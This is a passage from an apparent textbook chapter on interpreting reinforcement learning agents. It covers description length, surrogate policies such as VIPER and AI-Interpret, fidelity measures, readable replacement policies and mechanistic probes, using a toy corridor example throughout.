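### Forty thousand policies in plain code

Testing simulatability on people is expensive. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to test it without them. They distilled expert neural networks for a range of tasks into about 40,000 simpler policies, training each policy to imitate an expert. The policies included linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests use weighted sums, and small neural networks.

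A programmer can write a neural network in a couple of lines by calling a library that multiplies matrices, but those lines stand for many calculations. To compare the policies fairly, Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each one, rewriting it as sequential code in which every operation appears explicitly. For the corridor's 82-number network, unfolding would turn two short lines into 64 multiplications and the accompanying additions, while the one-test tree would remain a single comparison.

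They measured the unfolded code's size in bytes and the time a computer takes to choose an action with it. These measures correspond closely to Lipton's two subtypes and can diverge in the way he predicted. Trees did better than small networks on time, because a tree runs only one of its paths for each decision, but networks could do better than trees on size.

When Kohler and colleagues measured the policies without unfolding them, policies of the same class received almost the same scores however many parameters they had. By that standard, a tree with many leaves is about as interpretable as a tree with a few, which contradicts the findings of studies with people. When they unfolded the policies first, the results broadly agreed with those studies.

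They also found that simpler policies sometimes earned as much return as more complex ones, and sometimes more. No class of policy had the best trade-off between simplicity and return on every task. This undermines the common habit of calling a method interpretable because it produces trees or programs, without measuring the particular tree or program it produced.

Program size and running time still only approximate how hard a program is for a person to understand. Multiplying 0.371 by 2.84 is about as easy for a processor as comparing two numbers, but it is harder for a person. Renaming "has the key" to "x7" throughout a program would make it much harder to understand, but would barely change its size and would not change its running time. Unfolding also stops at the policy's inputs, so if separate software first turns pixels into a list of objects, the measures leave out that software.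 A small, fast program may also rely on a trick that nobody can explain.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) builds on this work by adding the number of leaves as a measure and cutting branches off distilled trees. Up to a point, pruning made the trees smaller with no immediate loss of reward. The paper concludes that only controlled studies with people can show whether the smaller trees are easier to understand.

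### Counting what a description leaves out

None of these measures takes account of what a description omits. If the faulty agent's tree loses its second test, every count improves, and the description becomes wrong about four states. The *two-part code*, an idea from information theory, counts the omission as extra length:

total length = L(description) + L(agent, given the description)

L is a length in bits. The last term is the number of bits needed to correct the description so that it matches the agent exactly.

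For example, a corridor of 100 cells has 198 decision states, so a full table of moves takes 198 bits, one for each state. If a tree uses 7 bits to name each test, 1 bit to mark each node as a test or a leaf, and 1 bit to give the move at each leaf, then the one-test tree takes 12 bits. Corrections take 8 bits to say how many there are, plus 8 bits to name each state where the tree is wrong.

If an agent goes the wrong way whenever it is past cell 50 without the key, the one-test tree is wrong about 49 states, and correcting it brings the total to 412 bits, more than twice the length of the table. Adding the test "is past cell 50" gives a tree of 22 bits with nothing to correct, for a total of 30 bits. If another agent goes wrong in just three scattered states, keeping the simple tree and listing the exceptions takes 44 bits in total, which is shorter than adding tests to single out each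 state. The shortest description therefore sensibly includes a systematic fault in the rule and lists stray mistakes separately.

Gauderis and colleagues build their theory on this code, with two changes. They set a tolerance for error and look for the shortest description that stays within it, rather than minimising the sum of the two lengths, which is the usual approach. Minimising the sum makes sense when the data are noisy and a good model should ignore some of them, but someone interpreting a network has the network itself, without noise. A tolerance also limits the error, whereas with a sum, a large enough saving in length could justify any error.

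The other change concerns what the description has to reproduce. It isn't enough to get the network's overall outputs right. For every component f that the description explains, a person who has only the description must be able to rebuild the component, giving a version f*, such that

d(f, f*) ≤ ε

where d measures the difference between the two and ε is the tolerance. This rules out "a mathematical function", since nobody could rebuild anything from it. It also rules out the two-line rule as a description of the 82-number network, because the rule says nothing about the sixteen units in the middle. The user can choose d so that it counts only the situations that matter for a particular purpose.

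Gauderis and colleagues measure the length of an explanation by adding two quantities. The *representation complexity* is the amount of description needed to specify the components and how they connect. The *interpretation complexity* is the amount needed to relate the components to human concepts, which they accept depends on the person. The sum is never less than the length of the shortest explanation, so reducing it is a reasonable way to search for that explanation.

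The worked example is a small classifier that identifies two animals and two colours from 64 input features. Each adjustable number takes 8 bits, and each component or connecting wire takes 16. The classifier takes 2,096 bits as one block. Splitting it into a shared stage, an animal stage and a colour stage reduces this to 1,824, but the colour stage still receives information it doesn't need from the animal pathway. Removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits and leaves two separate mechanisms that a person could describe one at a time.

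Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than the direction of the change. That holds for the last step, which removes both numbers and wiring and so shortens the description whatever the assignment. It doesn't hold for the comparison with the solid block. If each component or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the block would take 2,288 bits and the separated version 2,320, so the version that explains nothing would be shorter. The length of an interpretation therefore depends on how many bits we first choose to assign to each kind of part.

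A shorter representation can also be harder to understand, if people have no words for what its components represent. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count compression as an improvement only when it shortens the representation at least as much as it adds to the interpretation. They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter lengths to the kinds of components people find readable. But choosing that code requires knowing in advance which kinds those are, which is largely what researchers hoped to learn by measuring length. They also acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power. By such a measure, the few lines of code that train the corridor agent would be an excellent description of it.

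### AI-Interpret and its flowcharts

AI-Interpret, an algorithm by Skirzyński and colleagues, limits length directly, and they tested its results on people. In their experiments a conjunction could have at most five terms (d = 5), and a formula had to keep at least 70% of the agent's return (α = 0.7).

The decisions came from a planning game. A monkey climbs a tree by one of six paths, and the twelve places along the way hold hidden rewards or losses. Before the monkey sets off, the player can pay a dollar per place to reveal what it holds. The agent's policy decides which place to reveal next and when to stop. Even this small game has more than 16 million possible states of knowledge, too many to list the policy's decisions in a table. The vocabulary was also large, with 14,206 predicates generated by a grammar from 41 basic ones.

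The algorithm first turns each recorded decision into a string of true-or-false values, one for each predicate. It groups similar strings into clusters and ignores any cluster that holds less than 2.5% of the decisions. It then scores each remaining cluster, with higher scores for clusters that are large and that a formula describes well.

Next, the algorithm searches for a formula that fits all the decisions in the remaining clusters while rejecting the actions that the agent's policy rates as worse. It does this for every length limit from 1 to d, and estimates the return of each resulting formula from 100,000 simulated games. Among the formulas that perform about equally well, it picks the one with the fewest distinct predicates. If that formula reaches the required share of the return, it stops. If not, it removes the cluster with the lowest score and searches again, until it succeeds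 or runs out of clusters.

Skirzyński and colleagues turned the formulas into flowcharts by hand, translating the predicates into questions such as "Was the previously observed value a 48?" and revising the wording after testing it on volunteers. A player following the simplest flowchart reveals the far ends of the paths until they find the top reward of 48, then stops. This strategy earned 39.2 points a game, compared with 40.0 for the agent's own policy. The most complicated flowchart earned 7.0 points, compared with 9.3 for the agent's policy, or about a quarter less.

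Four online experiments tested the flowcharts. In the first three, one group had a flowchart and a control group did not. The fourth covered all three versions of the game and compared the flowcharts with a tutor that told players after each game whether they had chosen the best path. "Agreement" is the share of a player's choices that matched the flowchart, and all figures are medians.

| Experiment | Players analysed | Agreement, without and with flowchart | Expected score, without and with flowchart |
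|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Largest rewards at the end of the path | 157 | 46.6%, 74.1% | 33.25, 36.80 |
| 2. Largest rewards at the start | 146 | 44.7%, 65.7% | 22.85, 24.45 |
| 3. Similar rewards throughout | 119 | 33.5%, 54.0% | 4.00, 6.20 |
| 4. All three games, flowchart or tutor | 440 | 34.9%, 49.8% | 14.25, 20.10 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the gain in score in the second experiment. Skirzyński and colleagues think people had less to gain there because most already look at the nearest rewards first, which is the right strategy in that game. In the fourth experiment, the flowchart again made no significant difference in that version of the game.

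This is better evidence than a count of nodes because it shows that people could use the descriptions. The agreement figures need some caution because the researchers told and paid players with a flowchart to follow it, but paid the control groups for their scores. Some of the gap in agreement may reflect obedience as much as understanding. The scores are more convincing because they rose even though the flowchart groups weren't paid to raise them.

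The experiments also show that a short description can be hard to follow. Fewer than half of the players with a flowchart reached 80% agreement in the first experiment, and only a quarter did in the third, where the questions were hardest. After a long training session, players in the third experiment were tested on the flowchart's questions one at a time, without seeing the whole flowchart. The test therefore measured whether they could follow single decisions, not whether they understood the whole strategy.

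### Does dropping clusters simplify the agent or misdescribe it?

AI-Interpret depends heavily on being able to ignore some of the agent's decisions. Skirzyński and colleagues ran it ten times on each of twelve test problems, and it found a formula in all 120 runs. The search method it is built on, which has to account for every decision, succeeded in 26. A version that discarded decisions at random succeeded in 40. AI-Interpret's formulas averaged only 2.75 nodes when written as trees, and they kept 87% of the agent's return. But on average, the algorithm used only 59% of the agent's decisions to find them. A formula may happen to match some of the other 41%, but the method doesn't require it to.

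Leaving decisions out is sometimes harmless. If two places in the tree are equally worth revealing, the agent may have a habit of choosing the left one for no reason. A description that allows either choice loses nothing that a player would want to know.

The corridor shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a researcher records the faulty agent's move in each of the eighteen states, using a vocabulary that describes whether the agent has the key and which way it moves, but not its position. Without the key, the agent goes left in five states and right in four, and no formula in this vocabulary can fit both sets of moves. The four wrong moves form the smallest cluster, so they would probably be dropped first. The remaining moves would then fit the two-line rule perfectly.

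The test of return would not catch the mistake. The two-line rule always reaches the door, while the faulty agent never reaches it from some starting points, so the rule has a higher return than the agent and would pass even with α set to 1. The rule is an excellent strategy, but it is a false description of the agent because it leaves out the fault.

Dropping clusters is therefore acceptable for teaching a strategy, but a formula found this way describes the agent only together with its exceptions. Following the two-part code, we can list the decisions the formula gets wrong and count that list as part of the description. The formula is a fair summary if the list is short, but if the list contains a third of the agent's decisions, the formula describes a different, simpler agent.

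### Skills with no short description

A short, accurate description may not exist. The corridor's eighteen states allow 262,144 different policies, and only 1,023 descriptions are shorter than ten bits, so in any language fewer than one policy in 250 can have a description that short. But agents don't acquire their policies at random, and a policy that does well in an orderly world probably has some order of its own. Gauderis and colleagues discuss "explanatory optimism", the stronger conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. Their mathematical results don't depend on it.

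They argue that if their method fails to compress a network with a code that favours readable components, the failure indicates that the components have no simpler interpretation. That seems too strong, because any practical search might have missed a better arrangement. When AI-Interpret runs out of clusters, it reports only that there is no solution "for the considered set of predicates", which is the safer conclusion. For the faulty agent, adding the predicate "is past cell 5" would be enough.

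Adding words is the obvious response to a failed search, and it doesn't necessarily hide length. Defining a new word adds length once, but every use of the word makes a rule shorter. If the definition takes 60 bits and each use saves 7, the interpretation is shorter overall once the word has been used nine times. Experts in chess and medicine learn large vocabularies for this reason. A word that appears in only one rule just moves complexity from the rule into the definition, where it is easier to miss.

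Even this may not work for some skills. The steering in Seaquest, for example, could be many small adjustments with no pattern worth naming. Emunds and colleagues describe what they trained the skill to do and leave its execution to the network. Another option is to accept a very long description that people can follow one decision at a time, like the tree with a million tests. People could use it to reconstruct an accident, but not to rule one out beforehand.

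A computer might be able to do that part of the inspector's job. Some software can prove facts about a policy over a whole region of states, for example that it never chooses a certain action there. Kohler and colleagues timed checks of this kind on some of their distilled policies, and the policies that scored as more interpretable generally took less time to check. A short description is useful for a program too, although a program can process a far longer one than a person can and doesn't need familiar words.

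## Is a readable copy of an agent's behaviour an interpretation of the agent?

Software usually can't prove facts about a policy that is a large neural network, because the network is too complicated to analyse. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) copied trained networks into decision trees and checked the trees instead. Researchers call such a readable copy a *surrogate* and the training that produces it *distillation*. A surrogate can describe an agent or replace it, and a copy that does one of these well may do the other badly.

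### How VIPER copies an agent

The obvious way to copy an agent is to record its action in each state it visits and fit a tree to the records. But the tree will make some mistakes, and these can lead it into states that the agent never visits, where it has no examples to go by. An older method, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the copy act and asking the agent what it would have done in the states that the copy reaches. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that DAGGER uses only the agent's choice of action and ignores how much better that action was than the others. Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, uses both:

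1. Run the agent for several episodes, and record each state and the agent's action in it.
2. Work out how much a mistake in each state could cost, and resample the records so that costly states appear more often.
3. Fit a decision tree to the resampled records.
4. Let the tree act for several episodes, and ask the agent what it would have done in each state that the tree visits.
5. Add these answers to the records and go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

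The cost in step 2 is

cost(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return that the agent expects from state s. The second term is the return if it takes the worst available action once and then carries on as usual. In the corridor with γ at 0.9, a wrong step in cell 8 with the key reduces the return from 1 to 0.81, a cost of 0.19. A wrong step in cell 5 without the key costs only 0.05, so resampling makes the state next to the door about four times as common in the records.

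These figures are for a single slip by the agent, but a tree with a fault repeats it. Suppose a tree goes left in cell 5 with the key and is right everywhere else. One such step lowers the return by 0.14, but two moves later the tree is back in cell 5, where it goes left again, so it never reaches the door. Bastani and colleagues prove that a surrogate's shortfall in return equals the sum of the losses from its mistakes over the states that the surrogate itself visits. In the corridor, the discounted losses from all the wrong steps in cell 5 add up to 0.25, the entire return the agent would have received. Step 4 is essential because only the tree's own episodes show how often it comes back to cell 5.

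In the video game Pong, VIPER turned a network with a perfect score into a decision tree of 769 nodes that also had a perfect score. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. A tree of 3 nodes was enough to balance a pole on a cart. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly less than the network.

Weighting mistakes by how much reward they lose matters most when a single decision is crucial. Bastani and colleagues imagine a row of states with a large reward down a side turning near the left end and an almost equal reward at the right end. The agent walks left and takes the turning. A surrogate that always goes left matches the agent everywhere except at the turning, but earns nothing. One that always goes right earns almost as much as the agent, though it disagrees with the agent almost everywhere. Counting mistakes favours the first surrogate, while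 VIPER's weighting favours the second. Anyone who needs a working controller should also prefer the second, but it describes the agent wrongly in nearly every state.

Bastani and colleagues found a similar divergence in their own experiments. In a simplified Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. A program that searches for counterexamples then found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail there, though the researchers could not tell whether it failed in other cases. They repaired the tree with one extra test and proved that it never loses. The proof is useful to someone who uses the tree, but it doesn't show whether the original network is safe.

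### Fidelity or accuracy

The conflict is older than deep reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, researchers extracted rules from neural networks that classified examples, and they commonly judged the rules on four qualities, two of which were fidelity and accuracy. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defined these as

fidelity = 1 − P(rules(x) ≠ network(x))

accuracy = 1 − P(rules(x) ≠ truth(x))

where P is the share of test examples x on which the two differ. If the network gets an example wrong, the rules can agree with the network or they can be right, but they can't do both. Several studies had found that extracted rules were more accurate than the network they came from. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would drag their accuracy down to the network's level.

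Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two goals. Some wanted an accurate and readable system and used the network to find one, so they should ignore fidelity. Others wanted to understand the network, so they should ignore accuracy and treat rules that outperform the network as a bad sign, since such rules can't show how it works.

The dilemma disappears if the network follows the best corridor policy, because a surrogate that matches it in every state follows that policy too. But people mostly want to interpret agents they suspect of having faults, and with those agents they have to choose between a surrogate that copies the agent and one that follows the best policy.

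### Five comparisons between a copy and its agent

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, extended Zhou's argument to agents, where the conflict is worse. Classifiers have correct answers to compare with, but an agent has no list of correct actions, only a return at the end of the episode. And because actions lead to new states, two policies that differ slightly can end up in quite different situations. Bewley distinguishes several measures that look alike:

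- fidelity on the states that the agent visits;
- fidelity on the states that the surrogate visits when it acts;
- the surrogate's return;
- the gap between the surrogate's return and the agent's;
- the difference in *state-action occupancy*, meaning how often each combination of state and action occurs when each policy is in control.

The table applies them to two pairs of corridor policies. In the first pair, the agent follows the best policy, and the surrogate copies it except that it goes left in cell 5 when it has the key. The second pair swaps the roles, so the agent has the fault and the surrogate is the two-line rule. Episodes stop after 100 moves, and γ is 0.9. The last row gives the share of the two occupancies that does not overlap.

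| Measure | Good agent, faulty surrogate | Faulty agent, good surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on the agent's states | 13 of 14 (93%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Fidelity on the surrogate's states | 55 of 100 (55%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Surrogate's return | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gap in return | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference in occupancy | 84% | 84% |

The faulty surrogate agrees with 13 of the good agent's 14 decisions, but when it acts for itself, it goes back and forth between cells 4 and 5 until time runs out after 100 moves. It makes 45 wrong decisions along the way, all in the same state.

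A surrogate can also hide its agent's fault, much as AI-Interpret can when it drops clusters. Suppose the faulty agent runs for 100 moves, and the surrogate's only test is "has the key". With the key, the agent steps right 50 times and left 45 times. The surrogate has to choose one move for all of these states, so it goes right, which makes it the same as the two-line rule. A researcher who judged the surrogate by its return would conclude that the agent fetches the key and opens the door, when the agent has never opened the door.

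Fidelity on the surrogate's states would also be misleading here, at 93%, because the surrogate passes through cell 5 with the key only once. Fidelity on the agent's states reveals the problem, and Bewley recommends this measure as the default for understanding an agent. A researcher with a particular question could instead measure fidelity on a chosen set of states.

The gap in return is the least informative measure for this purpose. Suppose the agent always goes right and ends up pushing at the locked door forever, while its surrogate always goes left, collects the key and then pushes at the wall. They choose different actions in all eighteen states, but both earn a return of 0, so the gap is zero.

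Occupancy is the most demanding measure. Bewley notes that a surrogate with exactly the same occupancy as the agent must be the same policy, and so gets a perfect score on every other measure. In the corridor, this is true only for the fourteen states the agent visits. A surrogate simple enough to read will rarely match the agent's occupancy exactly, and without an exact match, reducing the difference in occupancy can make fidelity or return worse.

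Bewley found studies that optimised one of these measures and then reported another. In one, decision trees copied a set of car-driving policies. The largest trees were more than 99.9% accurate on unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Even at that accuracy, one wrong decision may be enough to put the car in a position that the training data did not cover. In another study, a tree copied an agent that played a Mario game, and the tree's reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's. Increasing the tree's depth from six to seven doubled its size without improving its reward.

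Bewley also criticises Bastani and colleagues for training a tree on its own states and then using it to prove properties of the network. This seems slightly unfair, since they mostly present the tree as the controller to use, but the criticism is a reasonable warning to readers who might think the proofs apply to the network.

Bewley calls a surrogate meant for understanding a "scientific instrument", and it does not need to be put in control. It also does not need to be a policy. One existing method builds a tree that predicts the agent's action and value function, and the environment's next state.

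### Replacing the agent

People who want a readable policy of their own can use a network to find one, then discard the network. The framework in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* first trains a network, then searches among the programs that the designer's sketch allows for one that imitates it. From time to time the program takes control, and the search adds the situations the program encounters to the set on which it must imitate the network. The search stops when the program's return no longer improves.

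One result is a short program that controls the accelerator in a car-racing simulator. It has access to 29 sensors but uses only the car's position across the track and its engine speed. If the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the program aims for an engine-speed reading of 0.44; otherwise it aims for 0.40. The programs earned less of the simulator's reward than the networks did, but they drove more smoothly and coped better with sensor noise. These differences would make the programs misleading as descriptions of the networks.

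*Interpretable Machine Learning* offers two possible reasons for the lower reward. Approximating a network may have made the programs worse, or there may be no short set of rules that drives as well as the network. The survey calls for a way to test in advance whether a good readable policy exists. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) focuses on the approximation, and observes that a tree that approximates an expert poorly also performs poorly. It proposes training the tree directly instead.

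More expressive tests can also help. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, let each test in a tree compare two features, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. Their method, INTERPRETER, then prints the tree as a Python program. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games. No program of that size matched the network in Tennis or in one of the walking-robot tasks. VIPER's main innovation, weighting states by how much a bad action there would reduce future reward, made little difference in these experiments, perhaps because the new tests already kept the trees small.

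A readable policy is also easier to correct. According to Seaquest's manual, players should rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for picking them up, so agents learn to shoot enemies instead. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the top of a Seaquest program that makes the submarine go up when it has a diver. The share of runs in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

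### The Pong shortcut

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built readable agents that work in three stages. The first stage turns the image into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. The second calculates relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds, using functions people chose. The third chooses an action from these concepts alone. The researchers trained this stage as a small network, then used VIPER to turn it into a decision tree. With some guidance from the researchers, these agents scored at least as well as ordinary deep agents on nine Atari games.

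When Delfosse and colleagues read the tree for Pong, they found that it chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball after a small delay. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated, so an agent that follows that paddle will usually meet the ball.

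The researchers then tested their agents on games from *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games. In one version, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible, and the scores of both the readable agents and the ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. In another, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball, so its position no longer shows where the ball is going. Kohler and colleagues report that many policies fail in this version too. This second test is cleaner because hiding the opponent changes the picture, and a network might fail on an unfamiliar picture even if it did not rely on the opponent's position.

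Delfosse and colleagues had trained the deep agents separately on raw images, so the tree was not a copy of them. Reading the tree gave them a hypothesis, which they tested on the deep agents by changing the opponent. Without that test, the tree would have given them no evidence about the deep agents.

VIPER's earlier Pong tree could not have revealed the shortcut, because its inputs described the ball and the player's own paddle but not the opponent. If the original network relied on the opponent, as similar networks did, even a tree with a perfect score would have misrepresented how the network played.

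A readable policy makes a shortcut easy to remove once people know about it. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained, and the new agent could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent. In the INTERPRETER program for Pong, one of the six tests used the opponent's height. Kohler and colleagues replaced it with the ball's height without retraining anything, and the program played as well as before and no longer did worse against the lazier opponent. The collection of altered games has also grown, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes more than 224 variations. Most are easier for people than the originals, so a fall in an agent's score suggests a shortcut.

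### Rudin's case for replacement

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that for important decisions, people should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She writes that "Explanations must be wrong", because a completely faithful surrogate, or readable copy, could replace the original. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user does not know which.

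The two-line rule is a counterexample to the slogan because it makes the same choice as the corridor's 82-number network in all eighteen states. Rudin would presumably call this a good reason to discard the network, and in the corridor it is. In a task with billions of states, nobody could confirm that a surrogate was perfect, because nobody can compare it with the network in every state.

Rudin's more important point is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different information. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS might use only those and still produce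 scores that a model based on race can imitate.

An experiment with INTERPRETER shows that a program can copy behaviour perfectly while using a different rule. Kohler and colleagues used it to copy a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which gives set amounts of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The resulting program gave the same amounts every time. The expert's rule depends only on the number of days since sowing, but the program's first test checks whether a measure of nitrogen minus that number is below −17.5. An agronomist still confirmed that the program relied on sensible features.

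Replacement avoids this problem because the readable policy is the one that acts. It also leaves one model to check for faults instead of two. Rudin argues that it need not reduce accuracy, at least for data with meaningful features. A model with three rules, using only age and past offences, predicted rearrests as well as COMPAS did. The Atari results are also encouraging when the agent has a list of objects. But a tree can be a good replacement without being readable, as with the robot whose tree needed 9,757 nodes.

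Most of these successes depend on someone supplying readable inputs. Bastani and colleagues, Delfosse and colleagues, and Kohler and colleagues all gave their Atari trees objects and positions instead of images. If a neural network has to find the objects, the rules leave that step unexplained, as they did for the corridor agent that saw only a picture. Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect detector that missed 5% of objects and misjudged positions by a few pixels. Agents that chose their actions with a small network still learned well on every game except Kangaroo. These agents can tolerate detection errors, but that doesn't make the detector any easier to read. The list of objects can also omit something important. Kohler and colleagues note that without the oxygen bar in Seaquest, no policy can learn to surface when oxygen is low.

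Replacing an agent with a readable policy doesn't help people who need to know about an agent already in use. An investigator who asks why a self-driving car braked needs to know about the policy that was in control, and can't learn that from a better, more readable one.

### Logical rules from recorded behaviour

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, from July 2026, uses its surrogates only to understand the agent, never to act in its place. Its technique learns logical rules from examples. Researchers first write a list of predicates, such as "another vehicle is in the same lane". Each recorded decision then becomes an example for which the rules should produce the action the agent took and no other. A solver looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. Under one of the rules it found, a warehouse robot goes forward if it is carrying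 nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

The study proposes four measures. The *activation rate* is a form of fidelity on the agent's own states, calculated separately for each action:

activation rate of a = (times the agent took a and the rules produce a) / (times the agent took a)

The earlier corridor agent goes the wrong way when it is past cell 5 without the key. Over all eighteen states, the two-line rule has an activation rate of 100% for left and 69% (9 of 13) for right. Overall fidelity would be 78%, which doesn't show that all the disagreement is about steps to the right. However, the activation rate doesn't penalise rules that produce both actions in the same state. A set of rules that did so in every state would score 100% for each action, though the solver tries to avoid such rules.

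*Feature coverage* is the share of rule conditions that mention a given feature. The remaining two measures compare sets of rules. *Syntactic distance* is based on how many rules the sets share, and *semantic distance* on how often they produce the same actions in the same states. "Go right if you have the key" and "go right if you have been to cell 0" have the maximum syntactic distance but a semantic distance of zero.

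In the warehouse, two robots must find and deliver shelves. The activation rate for the whole set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The study takes this as a sign that the rules increasingly match the agents' behaviour. But if the figure is a share of decisions, it's barely better than chance, since choosing at random among the robots' four actions would match 25%. The results for single actions are more useful. The rate for loading a shelf rose considerably during training, while the rates for moving and turning stayed about the same. A robot can combine moves and turns in many ways to reach the same place, whereas loading has one purpose. The loading rules also held up fairly well in larger and harder warehouses, so they may describe a skill that carries over to new settings.

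The two warehouse robots' rules became more similar in the actions they produced, but not in how the solver expressed them. In a different game, two agents guard a landmark from an opponent. The teammates' rules differed from each other nearly as much as from the opponent's, probably because each guard covered a different place.

In both tasks the rules kept changing after the return had levelled off, and the study concludes that the policies were still changing. That is plausible, but the study measured distances between sets of rules. Where the rules account for less than a third of the decisions, some of the change could come from the rule-learning. Comparing the policies' actions in the same states would settle whether the policies were still changing.

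### What a surrogate can and cannot answer

A surrogate can show what an agent usually does in a certain kind of situation, provided someone has compared the two in such situations. Its fidelity there determines the margin of error. It can also show where behaviour changes, such as the agent treating cells past 5 differently, and suggest hypotheses to test on the agent itself, as the Pong tree did. To that extent, it is an interpretation of the agent's behaviour.

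A surrogate is much weaker evidence that an agent never does something. If a surrogate agrees with the agent in all 3,000 states drawn at random from the agent's episodes, we can be 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than one in a thousand such states. The car-driving trees that crashed most were also wrong less than once in a thousand decisions. The sample also provides no evidence about states that the agent hasn't visited yet.

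Agreement alone also can't show which information an agent uses. Suppose the corridor has a lamp that lights up when the agent picks up the key. The network might go right when the lamp is on, while its surrogate goes right when the agent has the key. They agree in all eighteen states, so the surrogate gets a perfect score on every measure in the table. If the bulb fails, the surrogate still predicts that the agent will walk to the door, but the agent will stay in cell 0 with the key and push at the wall. To discover this difference beforehand, a researcher would have to switch off the lamp or look inside the network.

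## Must an interpretation describe what happens inside the network?

Many researchers want to look inside the network because behaviour alone can fail to show what an agent is following. The corridor agent follows a lamp, but until the bulb fails, it behaves just as it would if it were following the key.

The argument is strongest for new situations. A behavioural test covers a limited set of states, and many different computations produce the same actions in all of them. In any other state, the agent's computation determines what it does. An accurate description of that computation therefore gives a reason to expect a particular action, while a description that fits only past actions may be right by chance. The Pong agents, for example, seemed to follow the ball until researchers changed the opponent.

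The argument is weaker when tests can cover every state. In the corridor without a lamp, two networks with the same eighteen-row table will always act the same way, however much their calculations differ. Their behavior could still diverge if someone lengthened the corridor, damaged the networks or trained them further. In most tasks, though, researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the states, which makes the argument much stronger.

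### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the internal causes of a neural network's outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines it by four conditions an explanation must meet. The paper mostly discusses language models, but the conditions also apply to agents.

The explanation has to be *model-level*, meaning it concerns the neural network and not the larger system around it. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, combines a network that suggests moves and scores positions with a search program that tries out lines of play. A model-level explanation would leave out the search program, which is part of the agent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this limitation, since whole systems act in the world, and they attribute the focus on networks to the history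 of the field.

An interpretation has to be *ontic*, meaning that the things it mentions exist in the network. Someone could predict the corridor agent's moves by imagining that it works out the return from each possible step and takes the better one. This correctly predicts every move of the network that computes 2k − 1, but it is false as an account of the mechanism because that network contains no estimates of return.

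An interpretation has to be *causal-mechanistic*, tracing an unbroken chain of causes from the input to the action. Other kinds of explanation give a correlation ("it usually goes right when the lamp is on"), a purpose ("it goes left to fetch the key"), or a general law ("agents trained with a discount take short routes"). An example of a causal-mechanistic explanation is that the input for the key raises the activity of a certain unit, which raises the score for right above the score for left.

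The explanation must also be falsifiable. If that unit carries the information about the key, switching it off should make the agent go left even when it has the key. If the agent still goes right, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results also match, layer by layer:

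sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for every layer i

Here sᵢ is the activity the explanation predicts at layer i, and xᵢ is the network's actual activity there, over a stated range of inputs. This is close to Pan and Zhang's stricter condition for understanding, and to Gauderis and colleagues' requirement that a reader be able to rebuild each component.

These standards are demanding, and none of the studies below provides a complete chain for a whole agent. They establish parts of such a chain, mainly using probes and interventions.

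### Reading a concept with a probe

In the corridor's 82-number network, researchers could train a probe to detect "has the key" from the sixteen middle units like this:

1. Run the network in a range of states. In each one, record the activity of the sixteen units and whether the agent has the key.
2. Find a weight for each unit, and a constant, so that the weighted sum w·h + b is positive when the agent has the key and negative when it does not. Here h is the list of sixteen activities, w the list of weights and b the constant.
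3. Test the probe in states left out of step 2.
4. Train another probe of the same form on the network's inputs, and compare the two.

The comparison in step 4 shows how much of the probe's success depends on the network's processing. In the corridor, the probe on the inputs would be perfect because one of the two inputs already indicates whether the agent has the key. The success of the probe on the middle layer would therefore reveal nothing about what the network has learned. Success would be more informative for the agent that sees the corridor through a moving camera. A weighted sum of pixels is usually a poor way to recognise an object that can appear anywhere, so a probe that succeeded only on the internal activity would suggest that the network had learned to recognise the key.

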